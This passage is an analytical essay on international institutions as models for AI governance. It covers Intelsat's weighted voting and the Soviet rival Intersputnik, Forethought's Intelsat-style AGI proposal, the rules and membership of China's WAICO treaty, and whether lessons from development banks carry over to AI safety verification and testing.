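Members' votes matched their shares of the investment, which the negotiators based on expected use of the satellite system, estimated mainly from international telephone traffic. The founding treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), gave the United States 61.0 percent, Britain 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany 6.1 percent each. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 percent, but this looks like a slip, since that share would not have guaranteed the permanent majority Forethought also describes.

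The United States could win any routine vote alone, but a meeting was valid only if other members with at least 8.5 votes attended. Fourteen kinds of important decision, such as choosing the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 at the start. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so the United States also needed at least one European government. If sixty days passed without agreement on certain budgets, contracts, launches or satellite types, the requirement fell to 8.5 extra votes. Those three countries could supply them, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions.

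Countries that joined later could receive no more than 17 percent of the votes in total. The founders' shares would shrink proportionally, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6 percent (61 × 0.83). China has about 26 percent at the AIIB and needs other members' votes for any majority. West European governments joined both institutions, although a government that finds China's position at the AIIB excessive should find the American position in early Intelsat much worse.

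### Why the Soviet Union refused

The CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972), a memorandum that was secret at the time, lists three Soviet objections:

- *Votes*: weighted voting would have given the Soviet Union 0.5 percent.
- *A single system*: Intelsat aimed to be the only global commercial network, which Soviet officials saw as hostile to separate systems such as their own Molniya satellites.
- *Membership*: Intelsat admitted only members of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. This kept out East Germany, North Korea, North Vietnam and the People's Republic of China.

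The first objection was stronger than it sounds, because members needed 1.5 percent of the votes for their own seat on Intelsat's governing committee. The Soviet Union, which had launched the first satellite, would have had to share a representative with other countries. The formula had some logic, since most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic and the country would have made little use of the network, but it ignored Soviet importance in space.

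The Soviet Union would also have been paying into a system managed by an American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), which the US government had set up to build the network. When bids were equally good, Intelsat tried to distribute contracts roughly in proportion to members' shares, so Soviet industry could have expected very little work.

### The rival network

In April 1967, Soviet officials proposed their own organisation, Intersputnik, which would give every country an equal vote. The Soviet Union and seven allies presented the plan to a UN space conference in August 1968, and almost immediately the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, one of the seven. Nine communist countries signed an agreement in November 1971. By May 1972, the US-led Intelsat had 83 members and seven working satellites, while the Soviet Union was still testing a prototype for Intersputnik.

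Intersputnik's members were equal on paper. JAXA's *Agreement on the Establishment of the Intersputnik* gives each member one representative and one vote on the board, but the headquarters was in Moscow and only the Soviet Union could build and launch the satellites. The CIA concluded that Moscow would set all major policy. The CIA was not a neutral observer, but it is difficult to see how Mongolia or Cuba could have insisted on a satellite that the Soviet Union did not want to launch. Equal votes mean more at the New Development Bank, where the founders contributed equal capital and no member owns technology that the others depend on.

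### How American control declined

The 1964 agreement was temporary and committed its members to negotiate a permanent one. Forethought describes this as largely a concession to the Europeans, who expected to bargain from a stronger position once their own technology had improved. The permanent agreement, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (published by the United Nations, 1981), opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect in February 1973. It limited any one member to 40 percent of the board's votes and divided any excess equally among the other governors.

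Substantive decisions now needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes those three held. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could still block the first route by itself, but to block the second it needed three other governors to withhold their support too.

| Stage | American share of votes | Could the United States pass routine decisions alone? | Could it block important decisions alone? |
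|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the interim rules, 1964 | 61.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Lowest possible share under the interim rules | About 50.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent rules, from 1973 | 40% at most | No | No |

The permanent agreement also created an assembly in which every state had one vote, though the board still made most of the important decisions. Comsat gave up management of the system during the 1970s. The members kept the wording about a single global system but added a procedure for setting up separate ones.

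These changes addressed much of the Soviet complaint, but the Soviet Union still did not join. In 1972, when the new terms were already public, the CIA wrote that Moscow still seemed to think the United States had too much power in Intelsat. The Soviet Union was nevertheless willing to use the network. Under a 1971 agreement on the emergency "hot line" between Moscow and Washington, it was to build a ground station for Intelsat satellites, on terms that let it avoid formal dealings with the organisation.

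In the 1980s Intelsat's director general visited Moscow, and the two sides discussed a memorandum of cooperation, according to *Soviet space cooperation with Intelsat*. American officials worried about technology transfer. The organization's deputy head replied that Intelsat's existing rules would cover this and that membership would not give the Soviet Union a quota of staff posts.

The People's Republic of China joined Intelsat in August 1977, eight months after Taiwan's withdrawal took effect and more than six years before it joined the IAEA. Vietnam also kept its membership after the communist victory. Some communist governments were evidently willing to accept weighted voting in an American-sponsored body. China had no communications satellites of its own at the time, so it had more to gain from joining than the Soviet Union did.

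### What made the difference

The voting systems partly explain why the Soviet Union joined the IAEA but refused to join Intelsat. The IAEA gave it a seat that recognised its technical importance, while Intelsat offered it only a third of the votes needed for a seat. But other members could outvote it in both organisations, and it kept refusing to join Intelsat after the rules improved.

The disadvantages of staying out probably mattered more. If the Soviet Union had stayed out of the IAEA, it would have left Western governments to set nuclear safety standards and win friends among countries that wanted reactors, and joining required very little of it. It could run its own satellites without joining Intelsat, and lost only a service that it hardly needed.

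The shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons doesn't explain very well why the Soviet Union joined, because it joined six years before it backed safeguards. That interest does help explain why the Soviet Union became a useful member. Neither superpower could stop the spread without the other's help, whereas two satellite networks could operate side by side without endangering anyone.

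### Intelsat as a model for advanced AI

In 2025 the research organisation Forethought proposed Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best people at essentially all economically relevant intellectual work. Forethought thinks Intelsat fits better than the usual comparisons, the Manhattan Project and the European physics laboratory CERN, because AGI would have mainly commercial uses. It also points to Intelsat's speed. The founders signed two years after Congress passed the law behind the project, and the satellites covered the world by 1969. The United States kept control at first, while its allies got access to the technology and some influence over important decisions.

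Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a self-described work in progress, later set out a more detailed plan. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Members would ban training the most advanced models outside the project.

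The main argument for this plan is that the realistic alternatives may be worse. Forethought thinks an American government project would concentrate more power in one country, and competing companies would have less time to deal with dangerous behaviour by their systems. A UN-led project would have more legitimacy but seems less feasible. Forethought only tentatively favours the plan, and worries about bureaucracy and giving one organisation so much power.

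Security is an obvious difficulty. An online commenter on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* objected that a project with many member countries could hardly stop the technology from spreading, which alone might make the project undesirable. Forethought's later plan would encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and divide them among the founders, so that no one could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. It would also let every founder shut down the data centres. These measures are partly meant to prevent the United States from taking over the project. They would do less to stop spies, who could target nine governments.

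Forethought accepts that the comparison with satellites is imperfect in other ways. AGI would matter far more to armed forces, which would make governments reluctant to share it. Private companies now lead its development, whereas the US government controlled the rockets that Intelsat needed. American allies would have more bargaining power than they did then because they supply essential chips and equipment. This could get them better terms but slow the negotiations.

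A bigger problem is that Intelsat never had to win over its main rival. Forethought counts it as a success partly because Intersputnik stayed small. Forethought's own plan invites China to join, but not as a founder, because it assumes the United States would not accept that. Even if China bought every share on offer, it would have only about a quarter of the votes, too few to block a major decision alone. That is much more than the 0.5 percent Moscow would have had in Intelsat, but China would also have to stop training its most advanced models or lose access to AI-related trade with the members. The Soviet Union objected even to Intelsat's single-system clause, which was less drastic.

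If China refused to join an Intelsat for AI, the project would still face a capable competitor, which Forethought itself warns could lead to a race or a conflict. The project would then need a separate safety agreement with China. The IAEA is the closer precedent for that agreement, but Soviet support for safeguards came almost ten years after Eisenhower's speech.

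## What do WAICO's rules say, and who has joined?

In the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), China seems to have one vote, like every other member, and no veto. By contrast, China can block major decisions at the AIIB, and the United States began with a majority of the votes in Intelsat. Any state can apply to join WAICO, whatever its political system. Yet equal votes and open membership have not been enough to persuade any G7 or EU country to sign the agreement.

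### From proposal to treaty

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a declaration that Xi Jinping put forward in 2023, which set out principles but created no organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed one at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). China published a thirteen-point action plan at the same time. The plan's principles include respect for sovereignty and a focus on development, as well as safety and controllability.

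Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that November. By June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signing on 16 July came less than a year after Li's speech, whereas the AIIB took about twenty months from Xi's proposal to a signed treaty. WAICO had no shares to divide among its members, which probably made the bargaining quicker.

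### Is the agreement in force?

A state that signs a treaty like this one must also ratify it, or formally accept it in some other way, to become a member. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, according to Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean who has reviewed it article by article.

The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to the text of its decision. China's foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. In a decree published on 18 November, Russia's government accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Sputnik.

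That makes two approvals, if Russia's acceptance counts as a ratification. The agreement was therefore probably not in force in late November, unless a third government had approved it with less publicity. 曹 and 孙 reported that a Chinese spokesman was still talking about the process of setting up the organisation on 9 November.

WAICO can start work with any three states, which is a very low threshold. The International Atomic Energy Agency needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from a list of five leading nuclear powers. WAICO doesn't have to wait for the United States or any other country that builds advanced AI. Magliveras points out that the organisation will probably open early, but that its future would be in doubt if few other states followed.

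### Who has signed

The 29 original signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. That makes 28, and the other is presumably China. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister to sign. A photograph in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows Esther Dweck, Brazil's minister for public-sector management and innovation, at the ceremony.

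Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). That brought the total to 37. China now counts 38 founders, so the 38th presumably signed later.

Counting China, the 37 consist of sixteen countries from Asia, thirteen from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and four from Eastern Europe and the Caucasus. They include large democracies such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, as well as Serbia and Georgia, which have applied to join the EU, so the group extends beyond China's closest friends. Still, 38 signatories are only about a fifth of the UN's members. More than 100 countries sent representatives to the Shanghai conference that opened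 the day after the signing, and most of them had not signed.

Governments have said fairly little about why they joined. Ethiopia's technology ministry said membership reflected its commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The prospect of training and cheaper technology is probably a better explanation for a country with little computing power of its own.

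Magliveras expects that the EU will never be interested in WAICO, because its AI Act already sets binding rules. This reason is not very convincing, since China also regulates AI at home and EU members belong to several other international AI bodies. Many Western governments now seem wary of new China-led organisations in general, so WAICO's focus on AI may not be the main obstacle. In May 2025, 33 countries signed the convention creating another China-led body, the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong. None of them was a G7 or EU member, even though mediation has little to do with AI.

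### How members would vote

The agreement creates two organs, a Secretariat and a Council that makes the decisions. The Council meets in plenary session once a year and elects its own chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Two-thirds of all members must attend for a meeting to be valid.

The Council first tries to reach consensus. If it can't do so "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting. Magliveras does not quote a clause giving each state one vote, but the rule implies it by counting members rather than shares or contributions. Treaties typically give each member state one vote, and often leave this implicit, according to *Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024).

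With 29 members, for example, two-thirds is 19.33, so at least 20 must attend. If exactly 20 attend and all vote, a proposal needs 14 votes, because two-thirds of 20 is 13.33. The table gives the same calculation for the three states that could bring the treaty into force and for all 38 founders, assuming that everyone present votes for or against.

| Members | Needed for a valid meeting | Votes to pass with minimum attendance | Votes to pass with full attendance | Votes to block with full attendance |
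|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras puts the minimum for 29 members at 13 votes, but 13 out of 20 is only 65 percent. He also warns that, with three members, a single vote in favour could carry a decision. That can happen only if every other member present abstains and abstentions don't count as votes. If a second member votes against, only half the votes are in favour and the proposal fails.

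Abstentions could matter in a larger organisation too. Suppose 26 of 38 members attend and 14 abstain. If only the other 12 count as voting, eight votes, about a fifth of the membership, are enough to pass a proposal. The Council's rules of procedure will presumably settle how to treat abstentions.

China has no formal veto in any of these cases. In an organisation of 38, it would need 12 other members to block a proposal at a full meeting and 25 others to pass one. Even if the organisation started with only China, Russia and one other state, the other two could outvote China. China, like any other member, could block a proposal alone only at a meeting where very few members voted.

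This makes WAICO quite different from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, where one government can stop almost anything. A state in India's position could not have stopped WAICO from adopting a statement that nearly every other member supported. The Council should therefore reach decisions more easily, but members have less protection against decisions they dislike. How much this matters depends on whether the decisions are binding. Magliveras imagines WAICO adopting legally binding principles without a new treaty, but cites no article that would let the Council bind a member that voted against them.

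Membership is open to all states, and the agreement sets no criteria, but the Council must approve each application. If the Council put an application to a vote, thirteen of the 38 founders could block it, but China alone could not. If all 27 EU states joined the 38 founders, a proposal would need 44 of 65 votes with every member present, and the EU states could block it with five votes to spare.

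### Who pays, and how a member leaves

Members pay annual contributions, which do not give them extra votes. The Council will set the amounts using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The postal union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. WAICO's Council may also consider how developed a member is and what it can afford.

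Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose this model. One practical attraction is that nearly every country already belongs to the postal union, so WAICO's members can start from an existing scale.

The organisation can also take money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these contributions, and they may not distort the organisation's purposes. WAICO can also earn revenue from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean it could sell services to members and outsiders.

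A member can leave cheaply. It must give at least a year's written notice and pay whatever it owes. A government that joins WAICO risks little more than its annual contributions and some embarrassment, whereas governments that joined the AIIB bought shares and promised more capital if the bank ever needed it.

### What influence does China have without a veto?

China's best opportunity to shape WAICO will probably come at the beginning. The agreement leaves a lot to the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, which the Council has yet to adopt. Magliveras expects the rules of procedure to define the chairperson's powers and the financial regulations to fill in how the organisation calculates contributions. The states that ratify first will write these rules, and China has already ratified. With only three members, two votes would be enough to adopt them. States that ratify later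 will have to accept the rules or gather two-thirds of the votes to change them. Canada's late entry to the AIIB suggests that latecomers get less of what they want.

China is also the host, so the Secretariat's staff will work in Shanghai. The head of the Secretariat may matter more than the chair of the Council, which meets in full once a year. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation rotates its top post among its members, but Magliveras mentions no such rule for WAICO.

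Outside donations could be another source of influence. The Council has to approve them, but members that want training programmes and computing projects may be reluctant to turn down a large gift from a Chinese company. Donations also must not distort the organisation's purposes, but this condition offers little protection here because expanding access to AI is one of those purposes.

WAICO's functions include running a platform that matches supply and demand for AI among its members. China is by far the largest AI supplier among the signatories, so much of this business would probably go to Chinese companies. The Soviet Union had a similar position in Intersputnik, where every member had one vote but only the Soviets could build and launch the satellites. WAICO's members would be less dependent on China than Intersputnik's were on the Soviet Union, because joining does not stop them from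 buying American AI or using models that anyone can download.

None of this guarantees that China will get its way. Indonesia and Brazil have their own ambitions in AI, and a two-thirds majority will be hard to reach if the members disagree. But the formal rules are a weaker guide to who will control WAICO than to who controls the AIIB, because WAICO has little capital to protect and much of its work will depend on what China offers.

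### How much of the mandate concerns severe risk?

Only one of the four purposes in WAICO's agreement deals with AI risk. It is to "collectively address AI risks, challenges and impacts" while promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI. The other three are about making AI available to everyone, building an open and non-discriminatory environment for its development, and narrowing the gap between countries that have it and countries that don't.

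The six functions that are supposed to carry out these purposes include even less about risk:

- matching supply and demand among members
- helping members build up their AI capacity
- coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- cooperating on science and technology, including open-source AI
- promoting global governance and convergence with the UN's work
- cooperating with other international organisations

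The third function is the most relevant to safety, because common technical standards could cover how companies test dangerous systems. But none of the six functions involves testing models, reporting incidents or inspecting data centres.

The function on open-source AI could even make severe risks harder to control. Open-source models are useful to countries that cannot afford to train their own, which is presumably why the function is there. But once a developer publishes a model, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. A body whose main task was preventing catastrophes would at least want to limit which models developers publish.

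WAICO also covers only civilian AI, which excludes autonomous weapons and other military systems. Governments would have been very reluctant to discuss those in such a large group anyway. The line between civilian and military AI will be hard to draw for general-purpose models, because a civilian model that finds software flaws can also help an army attack a power grid.

The Council can set up subsidiary bodies, so it could create a scientific panel or a testing centre without amending the treaty. This would need at most a two-thirds vote. Getting models worth testing would be harder, because the United States is outside the organisation and the agreement, as Magliveras describes it, does not require China to show its most advanced models to anyone.

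### How WAICO compares with other AI bodies

Guey and colleagues' June 2026 comparison of fifteen bodies and documents is the most systematic attempt to show where WAICO fits among them. Using public documents, they scored each one's membership breadth from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body. They also gave each one up to five points for "formalisation", meaning that it has a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

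To measure what each body cares about, they scored how strongly it emphasises different principles (0, 0.5 or 1 each) and combined five of the scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index runs from −2 to +3. A selection of the results shows the pattern:

| Body or document | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
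| BRICS statement on AI governance | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

All eight Western-led bodies in the full set have negative scores. The study concludes that only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combine universal membership with an emphasis on sovereignty and development. WAICO has the same orientation score as the BRICS statement, so by this measure its main novelty is that any state can join.

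This conclusion depends on where one draws the line. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, is also universal, and its recommendation also has a positive score. Guey and colleagues place the recommendation near the centre because it combines development with human rights. But it scores only half a point below China's initiative, the smallest step in their scoring, so a different judgement on a single principle could have given the two the same score.

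The index is also not very informative about safety. WAICO would score +2.0 if it fully emphasised sovereignty, development, openness and safety but ignored rights (3 − 1), and the same if it fully emphasised sovereignty and development but ignored the other three (2 − 0). Someone worried about catastrophic risks would see these as very different organisations.

Guey and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether other researchers would assign the same scores, and that their fifteen cases are a small part of a field in which an earlier study counted more than a hundred institutions. They also consider whether they should have included the International Telecommunication Union as an obvious rival, since it has universal membership and works on the digital divide, but they answer that it is a technical agency and not a general body for governing AI. That distinction has looked less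 clear since the signing, because several of WAICO's functions, such as building capacity and coordinating technical standards, are ones that a technical agency might have.

Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the fifth is at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. They declare no competing interests. Scholars at a leading Chinese university may find it awkward to criticise a project that Xi has promoted personally, though these authors do say that WAICO had the least developed machinery of the bodies they covered. They have also published their data, so sceptics can rescore the cases.

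The study scored WAICO before the treaty existed, which makes the formalisation score out of date. WAICO now has a charter and voting rules, and the agreement provides for a secretariat and a budget, though neither seems to be operating yet. The treaty also lets us check three predictions that Guey and colleagues made:

- *Members would mostly be developing countries.* This was right.
- *The agreement would set no political conditions for joining.* This was right too.
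- *Few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI*, a group of mostly rich democracies. This looks broadly right, although Brazil and Serbia belong to both.

The predictions were not very risky, since China had already advertised an open organisation for developing countries.

### Supporters and critics

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing ceremony, which gave WAICO some legitimacy, but his attendance doesn't mean he endorses everything China wants from it. He had good reason to encourage WAICO because the agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to working towards convergence with the UN's own process on AI.

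The journal *Nature* took a clearer position in a 2025 editorial, under the headline that China was leading the world on AI governance and that "other countries must engage". But Guey and colleagues cite the editorial among the sceptical commentary on WAICO's unfinished design, so its support was qualified.

Magliveras defends WAICO differently, arguing that someone has to regulate AI globally and the UN isn't doing it. He writes that the UN's current initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. This is a fair criticism of the UN, but it supports WAICO only if WAICO can do better. WAICO's agreement contains no specific limits on AI, and the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, has not joined.

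According to Magliveras, Arindrajit Basu suggested in a May 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment that China would use WAICO's work to influence discussions at the UN. This seems likely, because if 38 countries agreed on a position in Shanghai, they could bring it to the UN as a bloc. Western governments coordinate in the G7 and the OECD in much the same way, so it is hard to object to the practice itself. The more serious worry is that members might support Chinese positions because they want Chinese technology.

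Before the signing, critics also asked who would fund WAICO and who would make its decisions. The treaty partly settles both questions, but it leaves open how such a broad membership would agree on rules that constrain anyone. It contains no such rules, which is probably one reason so many governments were willing to sign.

Another objection concerns human rights. The agreement's purposes, as Magliveras lists them, refer to human-centred and ethical AI but not to human rights or free expression. UNESCO and the UN combine development with rights, so WAICO's founders could have included rights and still admitted every state. The omission could matter in practice, because a platform that matches buyers and suppliers of AI could help governments obtain surveillance systems as easily as medical ones. The Council could refuse to support sales of surveillance systems, but only if its members wanted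 it to.

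## Do lessons from banks and security forums carry over to AI safety?

The lessons carry over fairly well to an AI safety body that publishes research or standards, but much less well to one that inspects data centres. The AIIB and the New Development Bank lend money, which their members want. A safety body might ask governments to hold back a technology they think they need and reveal some of their secrets to a rival.

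### Six tasks, and who has to take part

Most proposals for AI treaties involve some mix of scientific assessment, standards, audits and compliance checks, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). A safety body could also collect incident reports and help governments respond to emergencies. The table ranks these tasks roughly from least to most demanding.

| Task | What it asks of governments | Whom it cannot do without |
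|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Nominate experts and put up with the findings | Respected scientists, including some from the United States and China |
| Shared standards | Agree on definitions and methods | The states whose regulators and companies would use them |
| Testing of models | Give outsiders access to models | The developers, and the governments that could stop them from cooperating |
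| Incident reporting | Admit failures quickly | The developers, who have the data |
| Inspection of agreed limits | Accept a limit and let foreigners check it | The United States, China and the main chipmaking countries |
| Emergency coordination | Act within hours on a rival's warning | The United States, China and whoever runs the system |

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference in July that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This is good advice for the first two tasks, since a scientific report or a standard becomes more useful as more countries accept it. It is much less helpful for inspection, because if every country except the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, about 90 percent of the computing power in the UN panel's estimate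 would be outside the agreement.

### Rules that fit the problem

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) argue that governments choose an institution's rules to suit the problem they want to solve. In a *distribution problem*, all governments gain from an agreement but prefer different terms. In an *enforcement problem*, each government would gain by breaking the agreement while the others keep it.

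The argument over votes at the AIIB was mainly about how much power each member would get. A limit on AI training would mainly create an enforcement problem, because a country that secretly trained a stronger model might gain a large lead. Technical standards often create no enforcement problem, since nobody has a reason to break them once everyone has agreed. But a safety standard that forced companies to delay a profitable model would be more like a training limit, because companies would have a reason to break it.

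Koremenos and colleagues offer sixteen conjectures about how problems shape rules. Several of them matter for AI:

- A severe enforcement problem leads to a smaller membership.
- States that contribute more, or whose behaviour matters more, get more control.
- Uncertainty about the future leads to vetoes and flexible rules.
- Uncertainty about what other states are doing leads members to collect information centrally.
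- Rules become less flexible as the number of members grows.

These conjectures can conflict. A severe distribution problem favours a large membership because more members make more trades possible. AI probably has severe problems of both kinds. One way to resolve this is to keep the membership small and add subjects to the bargain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty added a subject when it offered civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. But the United States and China don't need anyone to give them AI, so a similar offer would work better on other countries.

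The theory also suggests that joining an organisation reveals little about a state's intentions if the state gives up little by joining. Signing WAICO's agreement shows that a government wants a say, and perhaps some training and cheaper technology, but not that it would accept limits on its own AI.

Koremenos and colleagues call their claims conjectures because they did not formally derive them, and each covers a single cause. The conjectures are still a useful guide to which of the older institutions resemble a particular AI task.

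### Why slow detection matters

An enforcement problem is more severe the more a government has to value the future before it will comply. Suppose two countries agree to limit AI training. Each gains 2 points a year while both comply and 4 in any year when it alone cheats. Once the other country discovers the cheating, the agreement collapses for good and neither country gains anything more.

If discovery takes a year, cheating earns 4 points once and complying earns 2 every year, so a government will comply if it values next year's benefits at least half as much as this year's. If discovery takes three years, it must value each year's benefits at least 79 percent as much as those of the year before (the cube root of one half). If cheating brings a permanent lead worth at least 2 points a year even after the collapse, a government will cheat however much it values future benefits.

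A development bank rarely has trouble detecting violations, because it knows at once when a borrower misses a payment. An AI safety body could take years to find a hidden data centre. This is probably the most important difference between the two, and none of the evidence about voting shares addresses it.

### What a bank has that a safety body lacks

The World Bank has power over weaker states because it can refuse to lend to them, but a safety body would have little to withhold from the United States or China. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, and the United States already restricts them on its own. In November, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) described new American curbs on AI chips as one of the strains on relations. If a safety body relied on those controls to punish violations, China could reasonably say that the punishment came from the United States as the body's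 sponsor.

Governments that joined the AIIB promised their own money. In AI, private companies own most of the advanced models, so a government's ability to keep its promises depends on its control over those companies. The companies also influence what their government is willing to promise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a report that technology lobbyists in Washington defeated a push for regulation by arguing that strict rules would let China take the lead from America. An agreement that let each country check the other's compliance would weaken this argument, though the lobbyists might then object to the checks.

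Armed forces also care far more about AI than they did about development loans. Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The promise is sensible, but it is hard to see how either country could confirm that the other was keeping it. WAICO avoids this problem by covering only civilian AI, but a body concerned with catastrophic risks could hardly exclude military AI.

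AI also changes faster than development lending. The AIIB's drafters could borrow from the charters of much older banks because lending for roads and power stations changes slowly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) began in November 2024 as a network of national AI safety institutes. It finished its first guide to best practice twenty months later, in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In their next round of guidance, members plan to pay particular attention to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own and which companies have been selling for some time.

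*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes to address slow rule-making with regular reviews of safety standards and mutual recognition of national rules. Regular reviews seem clearly worthwhile. Mutual recognition would save negotiating time, but it would require countries to trust each other's regulators, and the United States and China currently don't.

A crisis could speed up cooperation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the September 2001 attacks and the Cuban missile crisis both produced fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. Counting on this would be unwise, since an AI disaster big enough to bring governments together might also be too big to recover from.

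### What could take the place of creditors?

Bond investors could judge the risk to their money and charge a development bank higher interest for it. An AI safety body would need outsiders who could do something similar.

The easiest substitute would be for the body to publish its tests and scoring rules. Outside experts could then find mistakes and notice if it treated one country's models more leniently. But evaluators can't safely publish everything, so the most important tests would be among the hardest for the public to check. The Canadian institute's contribution to the network's work, as summarised by UK AISI, recommends withholding details about biological weapons, cyberattacks and ways of defeating a model's safeguards.

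Replication by national institutes would be stronger, because institutes can share sensitive material privately and repeat one another's tests. The network has already done some of this work. NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint exercise, led by Britain, Singapore and Japan, that tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. An embarrassing disagreement between institutes could damage a safety body's reputation, somewhat as a downgrade damages a bank's.

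The network's weakness is that the United States belongs to it but China does not. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, mainly represented the country abroad and did not test advanced models itself at the time. Several of its member institutions ran tests, but the quality of those tests was sometimes unclear. Chinese and American institutes would also need access to the same models. Anyone can download and test the open Chinese models, but testers need a company's permission to examine the inner workings of a closed American one.

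Customers are a weaker check. NAAIMES (2026) predicts that businesses and governments will need good evaluators when they decide how to adopt AI, so a trusted test result would have commercial value. However, customers mostly care whether a product works for them, and a model that could help someone make a pathogen might work well for its other users. The AIIB's investors similarly overlooked villagers' complaints. Customers also have no influence over a model that a company keeps for its own use.

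Insurers would probably be the weakest. They could charge careless companies more or refuse to cover a model that no outsider had tested. But they have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and they could not pay for the worst ones. A government running a secret project would not buy insurance.

Replication therefore looks like the best available substitute, if institutes from rival countries take part. Even then, it would only help outsiders judge the body's reports, not find models that nobody had declared.

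### How much can so few cases show?

Only five of the institutions compared here have a long record: the AIIB, the New Development Bank, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the IAEA and Intelsat. China helped to found the first three, so some of what they have in common may reflect Chinese policy rather than how rival-sponsored institutions behave in general. The two banks' decisions on Russia had the same cause, so they are closer to one piece of evidence about creditors than two.

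Timing also weakens the comparison with the AIIB, because few Western governments would now treat a new Chinese institution mainly as a commercial opportunity, as Britain did in 2015. China would probably attract fewer of them today with the same rules.

Governments also chose whether to join the AIIB, and those that expected it to behave well were more likely to apply. So their membership doesn't prove that they made it behave well. Nobody can study the institutions that governments discussed but never founded, though these might have taught us more about inspection.

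A further difficulty is that if governments choose rules to suit their problems, as the rational design argument holds, institutions with different rules usually have different problems too. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation makes decisions more slowly than the AIIB, but its consensus rule doesn't explain the whole difference, because agreeing on terrorism is harder than agreeing on a power line.

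### Which lessons survive for each task?

For *scientific assessment*, the evidence supports wide membership because nobody has to reveal secrets or act on the findings. *International Agreements on AI Safety* discusses the work of the policy researchers Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who recommend several complementary reports and want the UN panel to cover benefits as well as risks so that more states take an interest. Having several reports would also make it harder for one sponsor to control the findings, but governments could pick whichever report suited them.

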